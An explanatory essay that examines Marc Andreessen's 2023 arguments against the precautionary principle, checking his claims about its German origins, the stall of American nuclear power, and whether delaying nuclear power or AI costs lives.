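# Marc Andreessen's case against the precautionary principle, from nuclear power to AI

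## What did Marc Andreessen write about the precautionary principle?

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer and venture capitalist. In 1993 he co-created Mosaic, one of the first widely used web browsers, and then co-founded Netscape, the company behind the first commercial browser. In 2009 he co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also known as a16z. It invests in technology start-ups, including cryptocurrency companies and AI companies such as the coding firm Cognition.

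Andreessen defended fast technological change in two 2023 essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* (June) and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October). In both he attacks the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting on a possible serious harm before scientists have settled whether it is real. He argues that the principle is immoral, that its inventors meant it to stop nuclear power, and that the same thinking now threatens AI.

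### Weak and strong versions of the principle

The idea behind the principle is close to the proverb "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as one of the cases that motivate it. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos causes lung disease, and when the proof came it was often too late to prevent the damage. Lawyers and philosophers have drawn many different rules from such cases. The rules differ mainly in who must prove what before a technology may go ahead or before a government may stop it.

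Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the usual example of the weak version. Under it, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. It does not require governments to ban anything, and it does not specify who has the burden of proof.

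The best-known wording of the strong version comes from a January 1998 statement. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) had gathered 32 scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), people should take precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, and "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" must bear the burden of proof. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, writing for the Cato Institute, points out that this version doesn't require the potential damage to be serious or irreversible.

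Suppose a few laboratory studies suggest that a new pesticide harms bees, while others find no harm. Under the weak version of the principle, a regulator may restrict the pesticide before scientists agree, provided that the threatened damage is serious and the restriction is worth its cost. The regulator has to make that case, and the company can sell the pesticide unless the regulator acts. Under the strong version, the company has to show that the pesticide is safe before selling it, so unresolved doubt about the bees keeps it off the market.

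Both arrangements exist in law. In the European Union, pesticide makers must show that their products do not harm human or animal health and have no unacceptable effect on the environment. In the United States, the burden of proof for chemicals in general long fell on the regulator. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, described a law that required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove "unreasonable risk" before restricting a chemical. Congress has since amended that law. American drug law was already different, and Sachs cites the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines as an example of strong precaution.

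The strong version of the precautionary principle requires less proof from the maker of a risky product than it may seem to. Sachs, who defends it, describes a presumption in favour of regulation that the maker can overcome. He does not ask for zero risk, and he would allow a rule under which the maker has to show only that the benefits outweigh the costs.

### The June essay: five risks and a rejected "precautionary stance"

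Andreessen told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote "Why AI Will Save the World" because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). The essay, about 7,000 words long, opens with AI's benefits. Andreessen argues that human intelligence improves almost every outcome in life and that AI can add to it, so that every child could have a tireless tutor and every scientist a capable assistant. He concludes that developing AI is "a moral obligation". He then attributes the widespread fear of AI to the moral panics that he says important new technologies have always set off, though he grants that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern.

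Andreessen uses an economic model of regulation called "Baptists and Bootleggers" to explain who gains from the panic. The name comes from American Prohibition in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they believed drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited because the ban removed their legal competitors. In the AI debate, Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe. His Bootleggers are the heads of AI companies who would earn more if regulation protected a few government-approved suppliers from competition by start-ups and open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He adds that critics who receive salaries or grants for warning about AI are probably Bootleggers too.

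In this model the Bootleggers usually win. Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American banking reform that followed the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger. This is called regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules for their own benefit. He repeated the point on a podcast that summer, saying that big companies want "a government-protected cartel" (Fortune, 2023). The model concerns motives and results, however, and a Baptist may still be right about the danger. Andreessen accepts this and turns to the arguments themselves, which he sorts into five risks.

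Andreessen brings up precaution when he discusses the risk that AI will kill everyone, the risk he spends the most effort on. He calls the idea a category error. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. It did not evolve through a struggle for survival, he says, so it has no goals of its own and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. According to him, his opponents reason that because people like him cannot rule out a future catastrophe, society must adopt "a precautionary stance", even one that might require violence, such as airstrikes on data centres. The essay links that phrase to Wikipedia's article on the precautionary principle but never mentions the principle by name.

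He rejects the stance as unscientific, asking what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was near. The only reply he reports is that nobody can prove it won't happen. Andreessen places the burden of proof on those who predict catastrophe, who he thinks should produce a testable claim before anyone restricts AI, and he doesn't accept that he must show catastrophe is impossible. He also returns to motives, suggesting that some who warn of extinction want credit for the importance of their work, that some are paid to worry, and that the movement as a whole has become an apocalyptic cult.

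He dismisses three more risks. The first is that AI will damage society through hate speech and misinformation. He accepts that some limits on content are unavoidable, but argues that every system of limits grows into wider censorship, as he believes happened on social media. He says the fear of mass unemployment rests on the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. In his view, machines lower prices, people spend what they save on other things, and that spending creates new jobs. He rejects the fear of inequality because he thinks the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everybody, so ordinary customers end up with most of the value.

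The one risk on the list that Andreessen accepts is that bad people will use AI to do bad things. He grants that AI will make matters easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. A ban is no answer, in his view, because AI consists of mathematics and code that anyone can learn, and only a totalitarian state could suppress it. He proposes two remedies:

- Governments should enforce existing law. Hacking, theft, terrorism and the making of bioweapons are already crimes, and he knows of no proposed misuse of AI that is legal. If someone finds one, legislators can ban that use.
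- Governments and companies should use AI for defence, for instance to protect computer networks, to guard against biological attack, and to let people verify that a video is genuine.

Both remedies leave developers free to build first. The law applies to people who misuse a system, and new prohibitions come only after someone identifies a new misuse. This later became a16z's general policy. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, the firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argued for regulating harmful uses of AI and leaving research and development alone.

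Andreessen considers the greatest danger to be one outside the list of five, that China will come to dominate AI. This concern shapes the five-point plan at the end of the essay. Under the plan, large AI companies and start-ups should both be free to build as fast as they can, and the government should neither protect the large companies from competitors nor aid the start-ups. Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. Governments should work with the private sector on defensive uses of AI, and also apply it to disease, malnutrition and climate. Western companies, scientists and governments should work together to make the West globally dominant in AI. The plan gives the state a large role in promoting AI and defending against its misuse, but almost none in deciding whether a system may be built. In the closing lines, Andreessen writes that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" AI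 engineers.

### The October manifesto: the principle as an enemy

"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is a creed of 5,200 words in 15 parts. Many of its paragraphs are one sentence long, and Fortune (2023) counted 113 uses of the phrase "We believe". Instead of references, Andreessen lists "patron saints" and tells readers to consult their works. The list includes economists such as Friedrich Hayek, as well as @BasedBeffJezos, a leading account of effective accelerationism (e/acc). This movement began online in 2022 and wants technology, above all AI, to develop as fast as possible.

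Andreessen argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited, and that every material problem has a technological solution. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value and the rest goes to society. If that is right, the public bears most of the loss when a technology is delayed.

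Andreessen most wants to expand two resources, energy and intelligence, and for each he describes a technology that people are holding back. For energy it is nuclear fission, which he calls a "silver bullet" for nearly unlimited power without carbon emissions. He recalls that President Richard Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by the year 2000, and he blames "bad ideas" for having "effectively outlawed" fission. For intelligence it is AI, which he expects to prevent deaths from many causes, including car crashes and pandemics. He writes that any slowing of AI will therefore cost lives, and that preventing the AI that would have saved those people is "a form of murder".

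A section near the end is titled "The Enemy". Andreessen explains that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He lists twelve labels under which he believes a campaign against technology has gone on for six decades. They include "Precautionary Principle", "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Other enemies include central planning, bureaucracy and, as in June, regulatory capture and cartels.

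Andreessen then devotes a four-sentence paragraph to the principle, claiming that it "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". He says that its purpose was to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power, and that preventing it was perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. He writes that the principle still causes great and needless suffering, calls it "deeply immoral" and demands that society discard it.

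### The definition he works with

Andreessen does not explain in the manifesto what he takes the principle to require, but he did in a 2023 interview with the neurobiologist Andrew Huberman. In Huberman Lab's *Marc Andreessen*, he describes it as the rule that inventors must "prove that it will not have negative effects before they roll it out". This is the strong version, since it puts the burden of proof on the inventor. It is also the strictest form of that version, because it requires proof that there will be no bad effects at all, while Sachs would let a company go ahead with a product that carries some risk. The weak version, under which uncertainty is merely no excuse for delaying precautions, does not come up.

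Andreessen's main objection is that the principle, strictly worded, works as a ban, because no engineer can prove that something will never happen. He says the German Greens came up with it in the 1970s and demanded proof that reactors would never melt down. He told Huberman that people in Washington were now making the same demand of AI, by asking developers to show that nobody could ever use it for bad things. He allowed that "the details matter" from one technology to the next, and he asked for attention to opportunity cost, the benefit people lose when they do not use a technology. When Huberman summed up his position as going all in on AI and adding safety constraints as needed, Andreessen replied that society should have treated nuclear power the same way.

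### Four separate claims

Andreessen runs several claims together in these passages, and a reader could accept some of them and reject others.

1. The inventors of the precautionary principle created it to stop civilian nuclear power. This is a claim about where an idea came from and what its authors wanted.
2. The principle did stop nuclear power. This is a claim about causes, and it could be true even if the principle began somewhere else. In the interview Andreessen adds that the result was a greater use of coal.
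3. The principle would have prevented nearly all progress if people had always followed it. The answer may depend on the version, because a duty to prove complete harmlessness would block far more than a rule against using uncertainty as an excuse.
4. Slowing AI kills people. Here Andreessen combines a prediction, that faster AI would save lives, with a moral judgement, that preventing or delaying such a technology amounts to killing those it would have saved.

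## Was the principle invented to stop nuclear power, and did it?

In the Huberman Lab interview, Andreessen called precaution "a new idea in the 1970s" and said that before then people "just invented things and rolled them out". Andreessen also claims that the German Greens devised the principle solely to end civilian nuclear power, and that the same philosophy then stopped reactors in the United States. He has the decade roughly right, but the German record contradicts most of the rest. Whether precaution caused the American slowdown is harder to judge, because several causes acted at once.

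### The principle's origin in German environmental policy

The English phrase "precautionary principle" is a translation of *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the German legal principle of foresight or precaution. It became federal policy in October 1971 with the environmental programme of Chancellor Willy Brandt's government, a coalition of Social Democrats and the liberal Free Democrats. *Analyse des Umweltprogramms der Bundesregierung von 1971 und dazugehörigem Materialband* (Martinez and Stelljes, 2022) names the programme's main initiators as the interior minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher, his state secretary Günter Hartkopf, and the official Peter Menke-Glückert. One motive was that Genscher's party, the Free Democrats, wanted to raise its profile. Preparations for the 1972 United Nations environment conference in Stockholm also influenced the programme.

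More than 450 experts worked on the programme in twelve project groups, which included delegates from business. The groups covered soil, waste, water, air, noise, pesticides and the working environment. According to the historical work that Martinez and Stelljes cite, the drafters considered technical progress and economic growth compatible with environmental protection.

Von Koller (2021) explains in *Wie Umweltschutz vor 50 Jahren begann* that by precaution the drafters meant that the state should prevent damage instead of dealing with it afterwards, as earlier policy had. Officials would do this by planning far ahead, studying pollution and its effects systematically, and sharing the data with scientists and industry. Precaution in this sense is a duty on government and does not require inventors to prove that their products are harmless.

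Parliament put the idea into law in March 1974 with the Federal Immission Control Act, Germany's clean-air act. According to the German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, section 5 requires the operator of a plant that needs a licence to take precautions against harmful effects on the environment. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* also traces the principle to air pollution, particularly the search for what was killing German forests. It lists the principle's elements, drawing on the 1974 act and a 1985 government report on the act. They include the promotion of innovation and a rule that the cost of preventing a hazard should not be out of proportion to the likely benefit.

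Activists founded the Green party in January 1980, more than eight years after the programme and almost six years after the act. Andreessen may have meant the wider environmental movement, which was older than the party. But ministers and civil servants wrote precaution into federal policy, and they were dealing mainly with pollution.

The idea also has roots older than the 1970s, though historians disagree about how far back they go. *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (O'Riordan and Cameron, 1994) follows the political scientist Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen in tracing it to German legal thought of the 1930s. *The History of Precaution* (Morag-Levine, 2014) traces it to the 18th century, when governments in continental Europe claimed wide powers to protect public health without first proving harm in court. The Prussian physician Johann Peter Frank set out a programme of this kind in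 1779, with rules for food, housing and the care of infants.

Andreessen's position also has a long history. Morag-Levine quotes Joshua Toulmin Smith, an English barrister who objected to the new public health boards in 1851. Toulmin Smith argued that those who allege that an activity is harmful should have to prove it, because officials could otherwise use health as a disguise for other interests. The dispute over the burden of proof is therefore much older than nuclear power. It also arose in the United States, which in the late 1950s banned food additives that cause cancer in animals.

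### Precaution in German nuclear law

Andreessen's claim has more support in nuclear law. Germany's Atomic Energy Act dates from December 1959, twelve years before the environmental programme, and it already made precaution against damage a condition of a licence. In the wording the Federal Constitutional Court considered in 1978, an applicant had to take "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The applicant had to satisfy the authorities before building. But the parliament that passed the act wanted reactors, and the court described the act as a decision to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

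Opponents of nuclear power did use the licensing rules. Citizens' groups formed in the early 1970s, and in 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-west Germany. In the following years, local groups challenged almost every new plant in the administrative courts. One of these lawsuits led to the leading German judgment on how much safety the law can demand.

In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder makes more plutonium than it consumes, which raised fears about accidents and weapons. A farmer living within a mile of the site sued. The regional court thought parliament, not officials, should have decided whether the country would accept the technology, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

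The Constitutional Court upheld the licensing rules in August 1978. Its reasoning, in the English translation of University of Texas School of Law's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), has four main steps:

1. Parliament had to take the basic decision for or against nuclear power, and it had done so in the Atomic Energy Act.
2. Parliament could leave the technical standards open, because fixed rules would soon fall behind the science and make plants less safe.
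3. The acceptable probability of an accident depends on the damage it would do. The worse the damage, the lower the probability must be.
4. Authorities may license a reactor even when they cannot exclude future damage "with absolute certainty". The judges called what is left over the residual risk.

Under the standard that Germany's environment ministry (BMUV) summarises in *Constitution and Laws*, authorities may grant a licence only if they can "practically" rule out the hazard. The ministry attributes doubts beyond that threshold to the limits of human knowledge. Calliess (2024) adds in *Planetary Boundaries, Precautionary Principle and "Climate Engineering" from a Legal Perspective* that every precautionary measure must be proportionate, since it restricts the constitutional freedoms of the people it affects.

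The judgment bears directly on Andreessen's main objection, that no engineer can prove a reactor will never melt down. The judges agreed that nobody can supply such proof, and for that reason held that the law did not require it. Germany's highest court thus declined to impose that standard more than a year before the Green party existed, though some activists may well have wanted it.

Kalkar still never produced any electricity. Builders finished the reactor in the 1980s, but the government gave up on it in 1991 after years of protest, rising costs and political opposition. The Greens later helped end German nuclear power as part of the coalition that legislated a phase-out in 2002. A conservative-led government set a faster timetable in 2011 after the Fukushima accident, and the last reactors closed in April 2023. Elected majorities chose to give up a technology that the licensing law had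 allowed for decades.

### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

The United States applied strong precaution in reactor licensing long before the German programme. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company had to satisfy the federal government that a reactor would be safe before building or running it. The standard was adequate protection of the public, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 1975 that this did not mean perfect assurance. Applicants bore the burden of proof during both the industry's boom and its collapse, so that burden alone cannot explain why the boom ended.

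American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and four in 1975. They placed their last orders of the century in 1978. In all, they cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered after 1973.

Utilities cancelled nuclear plants partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Before the 1973 oil crisis, American electricity use grew by about 7% a year, which doubles consumption in a decade. Afterwards, growth fell to 2 or 3% a year, which adds only about a quarter to a third in a decade. Utilities that had planned for a doubling no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered, and they cancelled coal plants as well.

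Another factor was the cost of borrowing. Most of a nuclear plant's cost comes before it sells any electricity, so interest rates and delays greatly affect the final bill. A dollar borrowed for ten years grows to about $1.80 at 6% interest and about $3.10 at 12%. The US prime lending rate passed 20% in 1980.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, came after orders for new plants had stopped, but it affected plants still under construction. Regulators suspended licensing for a time, then required design changes to plants that were already partly built. Some of the cancellations resulted from these measures.

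But regulation had already been tightening before the accident. A 1971 court decision forced the government to carry out full environmental reviews of new reactors, and safety rules became more numerous and detailed through the decade. Anyone who argues that precaution stopped nuclear power has to show how much of the rise in costs these rules caused.

Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. They combined five decades of American cost data with a model that estimates a plant's cost from its components. Later plants of a given design cost more than the first one, the opposite of what happens in most industries. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost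 of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

These results count against the idea that safety rules did all the damage, but the rules may still have done some of it. When a regulator changes a requirement halfway through construction, engineers have to redraw plans and crews stand idle. Much of the resulting expense appears in the accounts as supervision or low productivity, so the categories don't cleanly separate the costs of regulation from those of poor management.

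Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. These were "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. Costs rose steeply in the United States but much less in many other countries, and in South Korea they fell. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear power does not have to become more expensive as a country builds more of it.

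Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that overnight cost leaves out interest, which long delays make one of the largest expenses. They also objected that the data were selectively chosen and included early demonstration reactors that distort the trend. Their objections weaken the claim that nuclear power was cheap elsewhere. The difference between countries is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that something about American practice, whether regulation, management or the variety of reactor designs, made the problem worse.

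### ALARA and the linear no-threshold model

Andreessen's argument requires an American rule that resembles the precautionary principle. The closest candidate is regulators' approach to small doses of radiation, which combines a scientific assumption with a legal duty.

The assumption is the linear no-threshold model, under which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and no dose is safe. Its main evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Scientists can see extra cancers among people who received roughly 100 millisieverts of radiation or more. An average American receives about three millisieverts a year from natural sources. Below 100 millisieverts, any effect is too small to separate from the ordinary rate of cancer, so regulators assume that risk stays proportional to dose all the way down to zero.

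A common estimate of the added risk of fatal cancer is about 5% per 1,000 millisieverts of radiation. If risk rises in proportion to dose, 100 millisieverts adds 0.5%, and a tenth of a millisievert adds one chance in 200,000. That is negligible for one person, but if a million people each receive a tenth of a millisievert, the linear model predicts five deaths, which nobody could confirm or refute by counting.

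If every dose does some harm, a plant that stays under the legal limit can still reduce harm by lowering doses further. American rules therefore require operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Operators may consider cost when deciding what is reasonable. In 1975 regulators set a value of $1,000 for each 10 millisieverts of dose avoided, added up over everyone exposed, for judging whether equipment to reduce radioactive releases was worthwhile.

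In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), the engineer Jack Devanney argues that ALARA has no stopping point. Whenever nuclear power is cheaper than its rivals, he says, a regulator can decide that the industry can afford more protection, and the cost advantage disappears. On this view, ALARA does what Andreessen says the precautionary principle does, even though no official asks for proof of zero risk.

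There is good reason to doubt that the ALARA rule explains most of the American slowdown. ALARA governs doses from normal operation, but many of the expensive requirements of the 1970s, such as emergency cooling, fire protection and earthquake supports, were meant to prevent accidents. France also accepted the linear model and ALARA, and it built more than 50 reactors. Devanney's supporters can answer that American officials applied the rule more harshly, and that belief in the linear model made every accident look worse. That is plausible, but it attributes the slowdown to the regulator's culture rather than to the principle.

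Scientists still disagree about whether the linear model holds at low doses. The French Academy of Sciences doubted in 2005 that it does, while a committee of the American National Academies judged in 2006 that the evidence fitted the model. The model is precautionary only in the sense that regulators assume some harm, rather than none, where data are lacking. That is closer to the weak version of the principle than to the version Andreessen described on the Huberman Lab podcast.

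### Nixon, the Commission and the "40 years"

Andreessen has given different dates for Project Independence, President Nixon's supposed plan for 1,000 reactors. The manifesto puts the announcement in 1973 and completion in 2000, while in the Huberman interview he put them in 1971 and 1980. He repeated the 1980 completion date in Pethokoukis's *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* and the 1971 announcement date in a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024).

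The manifesto gives the right year for Project Independence. Nixon announced it on television in November 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, with the goal of ending the need for foreign energy by 1980. He asked for faster licensing so that a nuclear plant would take six years to complete instead of ten, but he did not call for 1,000 plants in that speech. The number matches a forecast by the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power and expected about 1,000 reactors by the end of the century. The forecast was made when electricity demand was doubling every decade, so it is weak evidence of what the country would have built without its regulators.

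Andreessen also says that Nixon created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then blocked the plan. Nixon had proposed splitting the old agency, but he resigned in August 1974, and President Gerald Ford signed the law in October. Reactor orders were already collapsing when the new Commission opened in January 1975.

Andreessen's statement that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "didn't approve a new nuclear power plant for 40 years" is wrong. The Commission issued construction permits until 1978 and allowed dozens of reactors to start operating in the 1980s and 1990s. It approved no new construction for 34 years, from 1978 until February 2012, when it licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. For most of that period, no utility was asking to build a reactor. Andreessen would be right to say that no American reactor ordered after 1973 produced power until the first of the new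 Vogtle reactors started in 2023.

Events after the 2012 approvals also complicate the idea that permission was the main obstacle. The two Vogtle reactors cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate, and were about seven years late. The Commission approved two similar reactors in South Carolina a few weeks after Vogtle, but their owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

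### The change in policy since 2023

When Huberman asked in 2023 whether elite opposition to nuclear power might fade, Andreessen answered "Not a chance" and jokingly recommended investing in coal, though he said start-ups with very small reactors might make people take a second look. By March 2024 his firm was advertising a talk in which he would cover "growing support for nuclear power". That summer Congress passed a law to speed up reactor licensing, with only two votes against it in the Senate.

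President Donald Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It gave the Commission at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. It also instructed the Commission to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, on the ground that they lack a sound scientific basis. In 2021 the Commission had rejected petitions to abandon the linear model. The order set a deadline of November 2026 for the final rules.

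## Does delaying a technology cost lives?

Delaying a useful technology can cost lives, and economists have estimated the lives lost after Japan and Germany shut down working reactors. Andreessen goes further, calling it a form of murder when people die because the AI that could have saved them was slowed. The economic policy writer James Pethokoukis later told him the line had bothered some people and asked him to defend it.

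### Seen and unseen losses

Andreessen based his defence on an argument by Frédéric Bastiat, a 19th-century French economist, that people judging a policy notice its visible effects and overlook what would have happened without it. For example, people notice a reactor accident but can't identify the patients who died because a cure came ten years late. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that if holding back AI slows medical progress, the resulting deaths are "every bit as severe and important" as shootings.

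Andreessen's argument that delaying a technology can kill people is partly right. If a new drug would save 10,000 people a year and its approval takes a year longer than necessary, about 10,000 people die who could have lived. A regulator who ignores those deaths will make bad decisions.

A regulator whose delay leads to deaths has not necessarily committed murder. Murder normally requires intent to kill, and both law and common morality treat killing as worse than failing to save. Some philosophers reject that distinction and judge actions only by their results. By their standard, an investor who puts money into cryptocurrency instead of malaria nets is also responsible for deaths, and Andreessen's own firm invests in cryptocurrency. They would also count the deaths that the delay prevents.

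Andreessen doesn't count the people whom delay protects. In 1960 an American drug reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more evidence of its safety. Doctors elsewhere were already prescribing it, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. Kelsey's delay spared most American families. Bastiat's argument about unseen effects applies to the children she protected as much as to the patients who die waiting for a cure.

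Andreessen said that millions of people die every year from the smoke of wood and other biomass burned at home, because the world has not rolled out modern energy everywhere. The deaths are real, but families burn these fuels mostly because they are poor or have no reliable electricity. More reactors in the United States would not by themselves have given them power lines or the money to pay for electricity.

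### What happened when Japan and Germany closed reactors

Better evidence for Andreessen comes from Japan, which stopped all its reactors within 14 months of the March 2011 Fukushima accident. Power companies replaced the lost output with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi asked whether people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes.

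They compared 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Before the accident, regions had relied on nuclear power for anything from none of their electricity to 44% of it, so prices later rose by different amounts. By December 2014 they were up 38% in Tokyo but only 14% in Okinawa, which had never had a reactor. Neidell and colleagues then estimated three relationships:

1. A 10% rise in price led households to use about 3% less electricity, after a lag of up to two months. They cut back more in winter than in summer.
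2. Each day below freezing raised the monthly death rate by about 0.7% compared with a mild day.
3. Freezing weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive. Prices made no measurable difference at other temperatures.

Combining these results gave about 320 additional deaths a year, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities had 28% of Japan's population, and if the rest of the country responded the same way, the national total was over 4,500. For comparison, Neidell and colleagues cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from Fukushima's radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

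The count for the 21 cities is therefore slightly lower than the accident's death toll, and only the national extrapolation clearly exceeds it. Prices rose even in Okinawa, so some of the increase had other causes. But the estimate leaves out deaths from the pollution caused by burning more fossil fuels.

Germany closed about half its nuclear capacity in 2011, and the main harm was pollution. Deschenes and two other economists estimated the effects by training a machine-learning model on power-plant data from 2010 to 2019, then using it to predict each plant's hourly output with and without the closures (*Out of phase*, Deschenes 2022). They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power, even after they allowed for faster investment in renewables.

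In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimate the social cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. Their 2019 draft gave a higher figure, about $12 billion. The often-repeated estimate of 1,100 deaths a year also comes from that draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020).

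Bastiat's point helps explain why Germany's nuclear phase-out stayed popular. Deschenes cites a 2015 survey in which 81% of Germans supported it, and notes that people remember Chernobyl but can rarely trace a death from air pollution to a particular coal plant.

The two studies also pose a problem for defenders of the weak version of the precautionary principle. Neidell and colleagues use the European Commission's definition, under which authorities "may take protective measures" before a risk is fully apparent. This definition lets officials act but doesn't require proof that a technology is safe. Officials can still use it badly if they stop a technology and ignore the dangers of its replacement. The Rio Declaration's requirement that measures be cost-effective would give an official grounds to keep the reactors running.

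But both countries closed existing plants with decades of operating records. Neidell and colleagues warn that the case for building new plants is different, because new plants are expensive while existing ones are cheap to run. For advanced AI, estimates of lives saved and lives lost are both forecasts.

### Would the principle have prevented nearly all progress?

Andreessen claims that the precautionary principle would have blocked almost everything since fire, and he is right under the definition he gave Huberman. Nobody could have proved that fire would never burn anyone, and cars, electricity and surgery would fail the same test.

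The claim is much less plausible for other versions of the principle. Under Sachs's form of strong precaution, supporters of fire would have had to show that warmth and cooked food outweighed the burns. They probably could have, although people often discover a technology's benefits only by using it. The weak version would have let a village restrict open flames in thatched huts before anyone knew for certain how fires spread, but it would not have barred fire.

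Medicine has continued to progress under strong precaution. Since 1938, American law has required companies to show that new drugs are safe, and since 1962 it has also required them to show that the drugs work. Companies have since developed statins, HIV treatments and many cancer drugs, though patients have certainly died waiting for approvals.

The Australian economist John Quiggin argues that the precautionary principle suits some fields and not others. Like Andreessen, he interprets it as putting the burden of proof on innovators. He writes that most people want that rule for new medicines but few would want it for new restaurant menus. Quiggin thinks regulators should have been stricter with financial products before the 2008 crisis. He also points to genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. In his view, that early caution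 allowed for research that showed fairly convincingly that food from modified crops was as safe as other food.

Quiggin considers solar power a better case for techno-optimism than nuclear power. Writing in 2023, he put new solar installations at about 400 gigawatts a year, almost the capacity of all the world's reactors. Comparing capacity overstates solar's output, because panels produce nothing at night and little under cloud. A year's new panels generate perhaps a fifth as much electricity as the world's reactors. At that rate, about five years of building would match nuclear output. A country that declines one technology may therefore lose less than Andreessen assumes if another can do the same job.

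The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed Andreessen's manifesto and shares its belief that technology usually makes life better, but he objects to some of the enemies it lists. He credits government research with the internet and much of the progress in vaccines, and consumer protection with making cars and air travel safe. He also thinks a competent bureaucracy could approve projects faster than courts do. In his view, some of the rules that slow a technology down also make people willing to use it.

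### An illustrative break-even calculation

Delaying AI would save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of human extinction enough. Suppose each year of delay results in D additional deaths, the delay lasts T years and the world has N people. The delay then results in D × T additional deaths. If it also reduces the chance of extinction by p, it saves p × N lives on average. It therefore saves lives overall when p is larger than D × T / N.

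The table uses a world population of 8.2 billion. The values of D are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Lives lost per year of delay | Break-even reduction, 1-year delay | Break-even reduction, 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.012 percentage points | 0.12 percentage points |
| 10 million | 0.12 percentage points | 1.2 percentage points |
| 60 million | 0.73 percentage points | 7.3 percentage points |

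The last row is an extreme case. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so AI would have to prevent practically every death as soon as it arrived. Even then, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction from, say, 5% to 4%. Andreessen avoids this result because he considers the risk of extinction from AI essentially zero, which would leave almost no risk for a delay to reduce.

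The calculation leaves out three things:

- **Future generations:** Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. Counting them makes the break-even point far lower.
- **Years of life:** Most people who die in a given year are old. If they would have had ten more years and the average person has 40, counting years instead of lives cuts the break-even point to a quarter.
- **Whether delay helps:** A pause might achieve nothing, or might hand the lead to less careful developers. In that case it costs lives however small D is.

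### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, built a fuller model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). A planner decides how many years to use a powerful AI. In his main example, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. The planner tries to maximize the chance of survival multiplied by the survivors' well-being.

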